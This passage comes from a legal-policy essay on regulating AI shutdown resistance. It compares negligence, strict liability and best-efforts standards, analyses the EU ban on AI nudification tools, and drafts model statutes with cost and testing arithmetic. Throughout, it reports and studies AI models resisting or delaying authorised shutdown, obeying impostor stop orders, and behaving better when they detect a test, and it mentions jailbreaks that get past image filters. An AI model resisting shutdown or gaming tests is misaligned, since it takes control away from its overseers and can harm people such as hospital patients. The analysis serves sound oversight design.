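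The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from toxic substances and other dangerous products. Nobody has measured the effect on AI developers. The effect is probably weaker for shutdown resistance than Ramakrishnan's general account suggests. In negligence cases, courts consider what a developer should have known, so failing to run a standard test may itself be careless. Outsiders can also test any model they can use, as Schlatter's and Biyani's teams did, so a developer gains little by avoiding a result that someone else will publish. OpenAI and Anthropic publish unflattering findings about their models, although large damages awards might make them more reluctant to do so.

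The disincentive is more worrying for models that developers use only internally, since outsiders can't test them, and for research into why a model resists. In a related complaint, current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies have weak obligations to share what they know about risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited the letter in its analysis of SB 1047.

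Strict liability would not solve the problem. A developer's knowledge would matter less, though juries could still punish the developer for it. Evidence that its model caused the harm would be even more damaging, because the victim would need to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights openly. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model. If it releases the weights, the victims may never prove which model was involved. Under either standard, this gives the developer a reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice, though under negligence a court might find that choice careless.

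### Making it safe to look

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could respond. A developer found liable for an injury could owe extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. A developer could also face penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable competitor used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

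These penalties would discourage ignorance, but they apply only after a successful lawsuit, so a developer that expects no one to trace the harm to its model can ignore them. The penalty for omitting a precaution that a competitor takes also has no effect if every developer omits it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully offset the disincentive.

A duty to test avoids the first of these problems, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models before release and keep records of the tests. In its July letter, Anthropic also accepted that developers should have to look into catastrophic ways others might use their models, although it opposed letting the state dictate how they do this.

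The law can also protect developers that find problems and report them. TRAIGA goes some way towards this by giving a defence to a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. American hospitals have a narrower protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, lawyers generally can't use the safety analyses that hospitals send to specialised patient safety organisations, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. A shutdown law could combine a duty to test with limited protection:

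> (1) A developer must carry out the shutdown tests the regulator specifies before releasing a model or using it in its own business, and must keep the results for ten years.
>
> (2) A developer that reports a result to the regulator within 30 days, and carries out a plan the regulator has approved, does not owe punitive damages or a penalty merely because it knew of the result.
>
> (3) An injured person may use the result to prove carelessness, a defect or causation.

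The protection in paragraph (2) is deliberately narrow. A developer loses the protection if it reports a dangerous result and then abandons the plan, and a patient can always claim compensation. Paragraph (3) leaves developers with some reason not to run tests beyond those required. A legislature could reduce this disincentive by also protecting voluntary research into the causes of resistance, as the patient safety law does for analyses, while keeping test results and logs available to victims.

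Someone competent must still check that the tests are conducted honestly. Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. The 2026 article notes that these capabilities are now emerging, and calls for laws that require developers to investigate the risks and give independent parties the power to check their work before harm occurs. That conclusion holds for shutdown resistance even if liability deters very little testing, because a negligence claim can't begin until the model has injured someone.

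## Applying a best-efforts standard

Under a best-efforts standard, a developer that takes the required measures complies even if its model still resists shutdown. French lawyers call this an obligation of means. The standard resembles negligence, but a regulator doesn't have to show that an injury or incident occurred, because the developer is in breach as soon as it releases a model without the measures. The legislature can also list the measures in advance, whereas in a negligence case a court usually decides after the accident what the defendant should have done.

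### How much effort

Statutes and contracts use several phrases for this standard, which differ mainly in how far cost excuses a developer from taking a precaution. "Reasonable measures" is usually the mildest, since it lets the developer weigh a precaution's cost against its benefit. "Best efforts" tends to demand more. In the English contract case *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the judge thought that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take all of them.

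"State of the art" refers to the technology, not the developer's budget, but it is ambiguous. Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three levels in a 1978 case about the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor. The lowest is the generally accepted rules of technology, which most practitioners already follow. The state of the art is higher and includes advanced methods that are not yet in wide use. The highest is the state of science and technology, which requires whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence.

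For shutdown resistance, a clear instruction in the system prompt is probably at the lowest level. Targeted training, signature checks and a separate off switch are at the second. The highest level might require a developer to keep its model off the market because no known method is good enough. A drafter who uses "state of the art" to mean the second level should define the term.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

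Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is the most developed example of this standard. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends a similar duty to other people whom the business may affect, such as a hospital's patients. A breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. When prosecutors charged London's Science Museum over Legionella bacteria in its cooling system, the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that they only had to show a risk to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. A British hospital that put an AI model it couldn't switch off in charge of its drug pumps might therefore be in breach before any patient was harmed.

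The leading case on "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued unsuccessfully that it couldn't be expected to shore up every road. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it before any accident happens. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the burden of taking it and the smaller risk it would avert.

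This is more demanding than the Hand formula. In the earlier example, the formula let the developer skip training that cost $600,000 a year, because 500 hospitals had already fitted off switches and the training would have prevented only another $160,000 in losses. Under *Edwards*, the developer would have to show that a cost of 3.75 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. British courts have not fixed a ratio. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, suggested at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could reasonably reach twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times the benefit for high ones. On those figures, the developer could skip the training if patients faced a low risk but not if they faced a high one.

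Section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Canadian defence of reasonable care also puts the burden of proof on the accused, but the British defendant has more to prove. A developer in this position would have to explain why it rejected each further precaution, using cost figures and test results that usually only the developer has.

The European Commission argued that the British phrase was too weak, because an EU directive required employers to "ensure" safety without that qualification. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007, finding that the Commission had not shown that the directive required liability without fault.

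Two other parts of the Act would be useful in a law on AI. The first lets regulators approve codes of practice. If an employer has not followed the relevant code, the court must find a breach unless the employer proves that it complied in some other way. The law can therefore list measures without making them permanent. The second lets an inspector stop an activity that risks serious personal injury, even if no one has broken a rule. With that power, a regulator could take a dangerous model out of service even if its developer had done everything practicable.

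### The Grok scandal and the EU's new ban

The 1974 Act predates trained models. The EU has since written a best-efforts rule with them in mind, in its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

It followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025 and that users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The law firm Paul Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority, and Britain's data protection and communications regulators. Euronews (2026) explains that no single EU law specifically prohibited these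 tools, so authorities had to rely on a mix of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platforms.

The package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, before the scandal, contained no such ban. Spain then proposed adding one. Member states were divided, according to their comments in a working paper from the Council of the European Union, *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Ireland was in favour but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Belgium supported the aim as long as it did not delay the package, Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws, and Finland opposed adding new prohibited practices at that stage.

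The Council nonetheless put a ban in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament did the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the final text describes what triggers the ban in more detail than either position did. Most of that detail is in a new paragraph, Article 5(1a).

### Article 5(1a), phrase by phrase

On its own, the ban on marketing, putting into service or using such a system would be strict. The provider of a general image generator would be in breach if the system produced one such picture, no matter what the provider had done to prevent it. Article 5(1a) narrows the ban to two situations for providers and one for deployers.

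In the first situation for providers, generating the material is the system's **intended purpose**. The AI Act defines that purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so an authority doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company privately wanted. No safeguard makes a "nudifier" app lawful. A provider can still market a tool for making intimate images of consenting people, but in recital 12 the European Union expects it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A line in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. Paul Weiss reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a blanket clause prohibiting a use doesn't help a provider whose marketing and examples make that use foreseeable.

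The second situation, which matters most for emergent conduct, applies if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A picture editor that can change anyone's clothes can usually remove them too, whether or not its developer intended this. Because the list includes training, the provider can't avoid the prohibition by showing that nobody specified the behaviour. Foreseeability is judged objectively, so avoiding testing doesn't help the provider either.

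"Reproducible" presumably excludes a fluke, but the regulation sets no rate. Suppose a prompt defeats the safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. An authority that tries it twenty times has a 0.2% chance of seeing a prohibited image, while an abuser who uses a script to try it 100,000 times will get about ten. Whether the outcome is reproducible therefore depends on how many attempts one expects the person to make. The outcome must also be possible without "significant technical modification". Substantial retraining clearly counts as one and a cunning prompt clearly doesn't, but it isn't obvious whether loading a small add-on file into an open image model, as hobbyists often do, counts.

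The safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate". Recital 12 lists examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material, taking foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account. The requirement that measures be effective is the best idea in the recital, because a simpler best-efforts rule could let a provider comply by installing the same filter as its competitors, even if the filter didn't work.

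The safeguards must also "reliably prevent" the material, and "reliably" sounds like a demand for results. Suppose users of an image service make 10,000 attempts a day to produce prohibited images and it blocks 99.9% of them. The service still produces ten a day, with perhaps ten victims. An authority could argue that this isn't reliable prevention. The provider could cite the recital, under which it is enough to reduce the likelihood sufficiently, and recital 14, which describes the ban as limited to requiring reasonable and adequate measures. The provider's reading seems somewhat better, since a ban on every failure would make the rest of the paragraph pointless. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and the European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines on prohibited practices aren't binding, so the Court of Justice will have to decide.

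The safeguards must include correcting "observed or reported misuse" after the provider has installed its filters. A company that runs its system through a website can block an account or change a filter the same day, so it has to do more than a company that has released open weights.

The ban's wording leaves a gap after launch, because it applies to placing a system on the market, which the AI Act defines as making it available for the first time. A provider that had adequate safeguards at launch but then ignored a hundred reports of misuse could argue that it had placed the system on the market lawfully. An authority would answer that a provider that ignores reports never had real means of correcting misuse. A drafter who wants the duty to continue after launch should state that explicitly.

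Deployers breach the prohibition only if they use a system in order to generate the prohibited material. Generating it accidentally is not a breach, nor is lawfully using a system that lacks the safeguards its provider should have built. For example, a marketing agency can make advertisements with a badly protected image generator without breaching the rule. Purely personal use doesn't make someone a deployer, so the rule probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home, and national criminal law has to deal with that case.

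Article 5(1a) therefore borrows from several standards. The rules on intended purpose and on deployers resemble an intent test, though the provider's purpose is judged from its documents. Foreseeability comes from the fault-based standard, the required measures come from best efforts, and the word "reliably" brings the test closer to a duty to achieve a result. This mixture is less tidy than a single standard, but it deals fairly sensibly with behaviour that nobody chose, because the provider is not responsible for an unforeseeable output and can't excuse a predictable one by showing that it meant well.

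The paragraph doesn't specify who has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. According to Euronews, providers must prove that their systems meet the standard. The word "demonstrably" in the recital suggests that providers should at least have evidence ready. But the regulation has no equivalent of section 40, so an authority that wants to impose a fine will probably have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

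Gathering that evidence is awkward for this ban, because testing a filter means trying to defeat it, and succeeding may produce child sexual abuse material. Recital 13 accommodates legitimate testing, but only where national law recognises a defence for it.

### Critics of the ban

Civil society groups disagreed about the ban, though most agreed about the harm. The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported the ban. Writing for the organisation in *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) said it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get round a safeguard, since users trade methods in online forums. They wanted liability only for providers and deployers that fail to implement adequate safeguards. They argued that a third party that removes a model's safeguards to build its own application should be liable instead of the original provider. The legislators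 adopted much of this approach.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups that AlgorithmWatch also signed, is much more critical. EDRi calls the distinction between intended and foreseeable outcomes "theoretically important" but objects to any liability that arises merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system. It also predicts that providers will filter too much, at the expense of sex workers, sexual health information, security research and lawful adult content. Finally, EDRi thinks the legislators should have used the AI Act's existing annual review of prohibited practices (Article 112), with proper consultation, instead of adding a ban to a simplification package.

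The final text only partly answers the jailbreaking objection. A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself put a provider in breach, but the provider must anticipate foreseeable ones. That seems right, because a safeguard that fails against a prompt anyone can copy from a forum offers little protection. The objection about filtering is harder to dismiss. Article 5(1a) penalises providers only for blocking too little, so a cautious company will block too much.

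Other critics think the ban does too little. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier app. Such a site may not be the provider of any AI system, so they recommend extending the ban to gateways and to misuse of open-weight models. They also propose British-style "failure to prevent" liability for app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

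### The first days of enforcement

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifier apps on their services. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act, which contains the ban. It also opened a complaint tool and published draft guidelines on the ban for comment until 8 January 2027. The announcement mentions no proceedings under the AI Act, though proceedings would be surprising so early.

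Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national market surveillance authorities are the primary enforcers and that many of them may not be ready. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, published before the ban applied, found that only eight member states had designated such an authority. One regulator said it had the skills but would have no legal power until its parliament passed a national law. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed one.

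The EU's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X would probably qualify on both grounds. A small nudifier app built on someone else's open model would usually fall to a national authority. Enforcement is therefore likely to be weakest against the apps that most plainly break the law.

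### A shutdown rule on the same pattern

Adapted to shutdown, the European rule might read:

> (1) A developer must not supply or operate an AI system if:
>
> (a) its design, training or capabilities make it a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that the system will act to prevent or delay an authorised shutdown of itself or another AI system, or will not halt within 30 seconds of verifying the order; and
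>
> (b) it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct any instance that the developer observes or others report.
>
> (2) A person must not supply a system intended to resist authorised shutdown, or use a system for that purpose.

"Supply or operate" makes the duty ongoing and covers use inside the developer's own company. The draft also avoids the weakness of an intent test, because the hospital model's developer can be in breach even if it didn't want the model to resist. But the draft works less well for shutdown than for images.

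The European ban is mostly about misuse. Somebody asks for the prohibited image, so the provider can look for suspicious prompts and block the people who send them. Hardly anyone asks a model to resist shutdown, so paragraph (2) would apply to very few people. The developer instead has to anticipate situations in which the model might resist, such as a shutdown order that arrives late, is unsigned, or would stop a second model. The draft should also give the deployer a positive duty, because a hospital that never uses its model for the purpose of resisting shutdown complies with paragraph (2) even if it has no off switch.

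A filter can also inspect an image before anyone sees it. Shutdown resistance is often just a failure to stop, so a filter has nothing to block. The nearest equivalent is a separate off switch, which makes the resistance ineffective without preventing it. If the law requires safeguards that "prevent" resistance, a developer gets no credit for helping its customers install such a switch. The drafter should accept safeguards that either prevent the conduct or promptly override it.

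The word "reproducible" is also hard to apply here. If a model resists one order in 10,000, a regulator that runs 3,000 tests has about a 26% chance of seeing it resist at least once. Across the 5,000 hospitals in the earlier example, the same model would resist about five times a year. The regulator could reasonably call that reproducible, but its own tests would usually miss it. The law therefore needs to specify the tests and set a limit on how often a model may resist.

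Shutdown targets could also create a problem like the excessive filtering that worries EDRi. A developer could meet such a target by training its model to stop for anyone, including impostors. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed impostors in the ShutdownMod tests. In a hospital, an outsider who can stop the system with a planted message may be more dangerous than a model that is slow to obey. The tests should therefore count both failures to obey legitimate shutdown requests and shutdowns triggered by impostors.

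The largest difference may be how much correction can achieve. When an image filter fails, the victim is harmed, but the provider can repair the filter before the next attempt. A repair would also work after a ten-minute delay at one hospital. It would do little about a model whose first serious act of resistance put it beyond anyone's control. A rule that relies on correcting reported failures suits frequent, limited harms, but a legislature worried about losing control of a model needs proof of compliance before release.

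Three further paragraphs would repair most of the other problems:

> (3) Safeguards may prevent the conduct or promptly override it. They are adequate only if they include the measures in the regulator's code of practice, or others that the developer proves to be at least as effective.
>
> (4) A system does not comply, whatever its safeguards, if it ignores orders or obeys fake ones more often than the regulator's limits allow in tests that the regulator specifies.
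>
> (5) A deployer shall keep a means of halting the system that the system cannot alter, and shall notify the developer of any failure to halt within seven days of the failure.

Paragraph (3) takes the code of practice and the burden of proof from the 1974 Act. Paragraph (4) defines "reliably" numerically and makes the rule partly strict, because a developer whose model fails the tests can't use its efforts as a defence. Testing for shutdown resistance is at least easier than testing for illegal images, because ordering a model to stop in a sandbox is legal and harms no one.

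### When best efforts aren't good enough

The most serious objection to any best-efforts standard is that the best available measures may be inadequate. If no developer knows how to make a capable agent reliably accept shutdown, every developer could comply with the standard even if all their models resisted shutdown. The law would then allow a risk that the legislature never decided to accept.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, however costly it would be to reduce. Below those limits, the employer must do what is reasonably practicable. Paragraph (4) and the Kalkar court's highest level use the same structure. The limits would be hard to choose because nobody has data linking a rate of shutdown resistance to a rate of injury, so the first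 ones would be educated guesses. They would still be better than no limits, provided the regulator revises them as incident reports arrive.

The measures can also become mere paperwork. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that supporters of AI red lines recommend. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had treated the work largely as a box-ticking exercise. AI developers face the same temptation, perhaps a stronger one, because a model can produce a plausible 200-page safety document in minutes.

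Regulators can reduce this risk by examining performance instead of documents. An inspector could order a shutdown without warning and time it, or plant a disguised failure and see whether the developer's monitoring catches it. The second condition in recital 12 also helps, because a provider can't demonstrate that a safeguard works by describing it. Some risk will remain, because developers will train their models to pass whatever test the regulator announces, and models may behave better when they detect a test. The regulator should therefore keep some tests secret and change them often.

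Another objection is that the regulator has to know what works, when even the developers aren't sure. If it writes a detailed code too early, companies may spend money on measures that prove useless and find it hard to get a better method accepted. Britain had this problem before 1974, when factories and mines had to follow a mass of detailed rules that were often out of date. The Robens committee, whose report led to the 1974 Act, recommended general duties supported by codes that regulators could change more easily.

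Because the developer has to show that its alternative is at least as good, the regulator only has to judge the evidence. That still takes expertise, and a weak regulator will tend to accept whatever the largest developers already do. A sensible first code would be short and contain measures that work even if nobody understands why a model resists shutdown: a switch outside the model's reach, signed shutdown orders, and logs that the model can't alter. The regulator could add training requirements once published tests show which methods reduce resistance in models other than those the methods' inventors chose.

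## Testing the drafts on one case

The standards are easier to compare on a single set of facts. This case is invented and uses round figures. A developer runs a model on its own servers for thousands of customers, who together give it 10 million stop commands a year. The model resists 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 a year. Safeguard A costs €2 million a year and cuts that number to 10. Safeguard B, which works only on top of A, costs another €20 million a year and cuts it to 1.

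This model is hundreds of times more obedient than the ones in the ShutdownMod tests. We also assume that the developer cares only about money and that victims sue whenever they can win.

### When each event does modest harm

Suppose first that each event does €50,000 of harm to outsiders, such as a hospital's patients.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Events | Harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
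| None | €0 | 100 | €5m | €5m |
| A | €2m | 10 | €0.5m | €2.5m |
| A and B | €22m | 1 | €0.05m | €22.05m |

Safeguard A prevents 90 events and saves €4.5 million, more than twice its cost. Safeguard B costs €20 million and prevents nine more events, saving €450,000. Under the Hand formula, a court would therefore call the developer careless for leaving out A but not for leaving out B. A developer that installs only A owes nothing for the 10 remaining events, and the victims bear the €500,000 loss.

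Strict liability for harm leads to the same safeguards, because the developer pays everything in the last column and A alone gives the lowest total. The developer also compensates the victims of the 10 remaining events. Shavell's point about activity hardly matters here, since €500,000 over 10 million commands is five cents per command.

An intent test would not cover any of this, even if the developer installed neither safeguard. A recklessness test might cover it if the developer had measured the 100 events and still refused to spend €2 million to prevent 90 of them.

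Under strict breach, a regulator fines the developer for each event. The developer gains by installing A if the fine exceeds about €22,000 (€2 million divided by 90), and by installing B if it exceeds about €2.2 million (€20 million divided by 9). A fine above the higher figure would make the developer spend €20 million to prevent €450,000 of harm, so a legislature should want one only if it thinks resistance is more dangerous than estimated here. These thresholds also depend on the regulator hearing of every event. If it hears of one in four, the fine has to be about €8.9 million to make installing B worthwhile.

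### A small chance of disaster

Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance that any event leads to a €10 billion loss. This adds €10 million of expected harm to each event.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Events | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100 | €1,005m | €1,005m |
| A | €2m | 10 | €100.5m | €102.5m |
| A and B | €22m | 1 | €10.05m | €32.05m |

Safeguard B now costs €20 million and saves about €90 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. A strictly liable developer would also buy the safeguard, provided the developer could pay for the disaster.

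If the developer has only €2 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss per event is then about €2.05 million, so B saves the developer about €18.5 million. Under strict liability it will not buy B.

Negligence does slightly better, for the reason Ramakrishnan gives. A developer that buys B counts as careful, so it owes nothing even for the one event that remains. If it doesn't buy B, it is liable for all 10 events, because B had a 90% chance of preventing each one, which is enough for a claimant to win. Buying B therefore saves the developer €20.5 million, half a million more than B costs. That margin is too thin to rely on, because if one victim in ten can't trace the harm to the model, the saving drops to about €18.5 million, which is less than B costs.

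A fine for each event avoids the problem because the regulator charges for the risk every time instead of waiting for the disaster. At €10 million per event, this developer would owe €100 million a year with A alone and €10 million with both A and B. It could afford either amount, and adding B is clearly cheaper.

All of this depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure. Safeguard B is worth adopting only if the chance of disaster per event is above roughly 1 in 4,600, and nobody could measure whether it is without living through several disasters.

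### Best efforts and due diligence

The outcome under a best-efforts rule depends on its wording. If the regulator's code lists A and not B, a developer with A complies in both versions of the case until the regulator revises the code. If the law requires the state of the art and B is a proven method, the developer must install B even when it costs 44 times what it saves, because that standard makes no exception for cost. If the law requires what is "reasonably practicable", the developer can leave B out, because a ratio of 44 to 1 is grossly disproportionate by any figure British regulators have suggested. In the disaster version, B costs less than a quarter of what it saves, so the developer must install it.

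A rule modelled on Article 5(1a) would be harder to apply, because "reasonable" safeguards would seem to mean A, while safeguards that "reliably prevent" the conduct might mean B. The numerical limit proposed earlier would decide between them. With A, the model resists one order in a million, which satisfies a limit of 1 in 500,000. A limit of 1 in 5 million would require B.

With a due-diligence defence, all 10 remaining events are breaches, and the developer has to show that it was diligent. In the modest version, the defence should succeed if the developer can produce its test results and a credible estimate of what B would cost. The developer then avoids the penalty, though the regulator can still order changes. In the disaster version, a developer without B would probably lose the defence and be fined for all 10 events. Buying B would restore the defence, so B is worth buying if the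 fine is above €2 million per event.

### What real fines would do

Fines larger than the yearly cost of B already exist, at least on paper. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. For breaches of a provider's duties under Article 16, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. If the invented developer has a turnover of €3 billion, its ceilings are €210 million and €90 million, both well above the yearly cost of B.

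Actual fines may be much smaller. In early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

American penalties are far lower. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's earlier figures as $10 million and $30 million.

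The two states' penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, but not to resistance itself. If they did apply to each event, and a dollar were worth a euro, preventing nine events with B would save the developer $9 million at California's maximum, which is less than B costs, and $27 million at New York's, which is enough to cover it.

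If the developer had promised safeguard B in its framework and then dropped it, the penalty for a single violation would be at most $1 million, a twentieth of the price of B. A more cautious company would avoid the penalty by leaving B out of its framework.

### What counts as one violation

That last calculation assumed a single violation, but SB 53's penalty section doesn't define "violation". By contrast, under California's AI Transparency Act, in *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, a company owes $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. Another California law, which covers the age signals that operating systems and app stores send, sets penalties per affected child. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.503*, the maximum per child is $2,500 for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

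For the hypothetical developer, the choice of unit matters as much as the amount. The table assumes one model version a year and a regulator that detects every violation.

| One violation is | Violations with A | Violations with A and B | Fine at which B pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each resisted order | 10 | 1 | €2.2m |
| Each version that resists at least once | 1 | 1, with a probability of 63% | €54m |
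| Each day on the market above a limit of 1 in 5 million | 365 | 0 | €55,000 |
| Each release above that limit | 1 | 0 | €20m |

Counting the versions that ever resist is the worst option, because a version that resists once costs the developer as much as one that resists 10 times. It also rewards a company for calling a new model an update. Counting days works only if the daily penalty is high enough to make the developer comply. At $5,000 a day, the developer would owe about $1.8 million a year and would keep paying.

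Counting resisted orders follows the harm most closely, but the drafter has to deal with an operator who repeats a command five times in ten minutes, and with one order sent to 1,000 running copies. One possible text is:

> One violation occurs each time a system verifies an authorised order to stop but fails to obey it within the next 30 seconds. Repeated orders to stop the same task count as one order. If an order goes to several copies, each copy that keeps running counts as one violation.

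A single software fault could then produce 1,000 violations in a minute and €2.2 billion in fines. The statute should therefore cap total fines, perhaps at a share of turnover, as the EU does.

A ban on releasing a model above a stated limit needs the release as its unit, so that the regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. A legislature could use both units, but a developer might then pay twice for one fault. The EU AI Act deals with this by having authorities consider any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement or activity.

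The unit also affects how long a regulator has to act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75c*, the AI Office has five years to act from the day of an infringement, but if the infringement continues or recurs, the five years start when it ends. A developer whose model resisted 10 times a year for six years could therefore still be held responsible for the first year's incidents.

### Who has to prove what

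Since nobody can prove whether the chance of disaster is above or below 1 in 4,600, the burden of proof may decide whether the developer has to buy B. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that B was a reasonable precaution, while under a due-diligence defence the developer must show that leaving B out was reasonable. Either would probably fail. The British test is even harder for the developer to meet. If it requires precautions that cost up to ten times their benefit, the developer must show that the chance is below about 1 in 58,000. Courts rarely make such calculations explicitly, but a drafter who worries about rare disasters should put the burden of proof on the developer.

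Logs are nearly enough to prove the event itself. This developer holds the logs because it hosts the model, so the law should treat missing logs as evidence against the developer.

The developer may reply that somebody else, such as a contractor who fine-tuned the model, caused the resistance. New York's Act expressly preserves the argument that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for any harm, but doesn't specify who must prove it. A shutdown rule should require the developer to prove it.

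A law can make fault a condition for any fine or treat it as one factor in the decision. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 99, which covers AI systems, lists intention and negligence among the factors that affect whether to fine and how much, along with the safeguards the company had in place and whether it reported itself. In the modest version of the case, a developer with A would owe nothing under the first approach but might owe a reduced fine under the second.

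Causation can also defeat good claims. If the developer left out A, each victim can show a 90% probability that A would have prevented the event, so all of them win. But suppose A cost €1 million and prevented only 40 of the 100 events. A would be worth buying, since it would save €2 million, but each victim could show only a 40% probability. All of them would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 40 events its carelessness had caused. A statute can prevent this by making the developer pay each victim 40% of their loss.

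### What a clean test proves

Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that resists more than 1 order in 100,000, and the developer reports that it found no resistance at all. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

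(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, about 33 times as many as ShutdownMod ran on each model. A limit of 1 in 5 million would take 15 million clean trials, more than the number of stop commands customers give in a year.

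*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators already use the rule when a side effect has never appeared in trials. It also notes that, paradoxically, the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The figure is an upper limit, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as an estimate of how often the model resists.

Requiring a perfect record would also reject good models. With safeguard A, the model resists one order in a million, which is well inside the limit, but it has a 26% chance of resisting at least once in 300,000 trials. The law could let the developer plan a longer test, since one failure in about 474,000 trials supports the same limit. The developer must fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. Otherwise, it could repeat the test and submit only the best result. A model that resists 1 order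 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once if the developer runs the test 20 times.

The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Similarly, if a developer runs 300 scenarios 1,000 times each, and resistance depends mostly on the scenario, the developer learns little more than it would from 300 trials, and the limit is closer to 1% than to 1 in 100,000.

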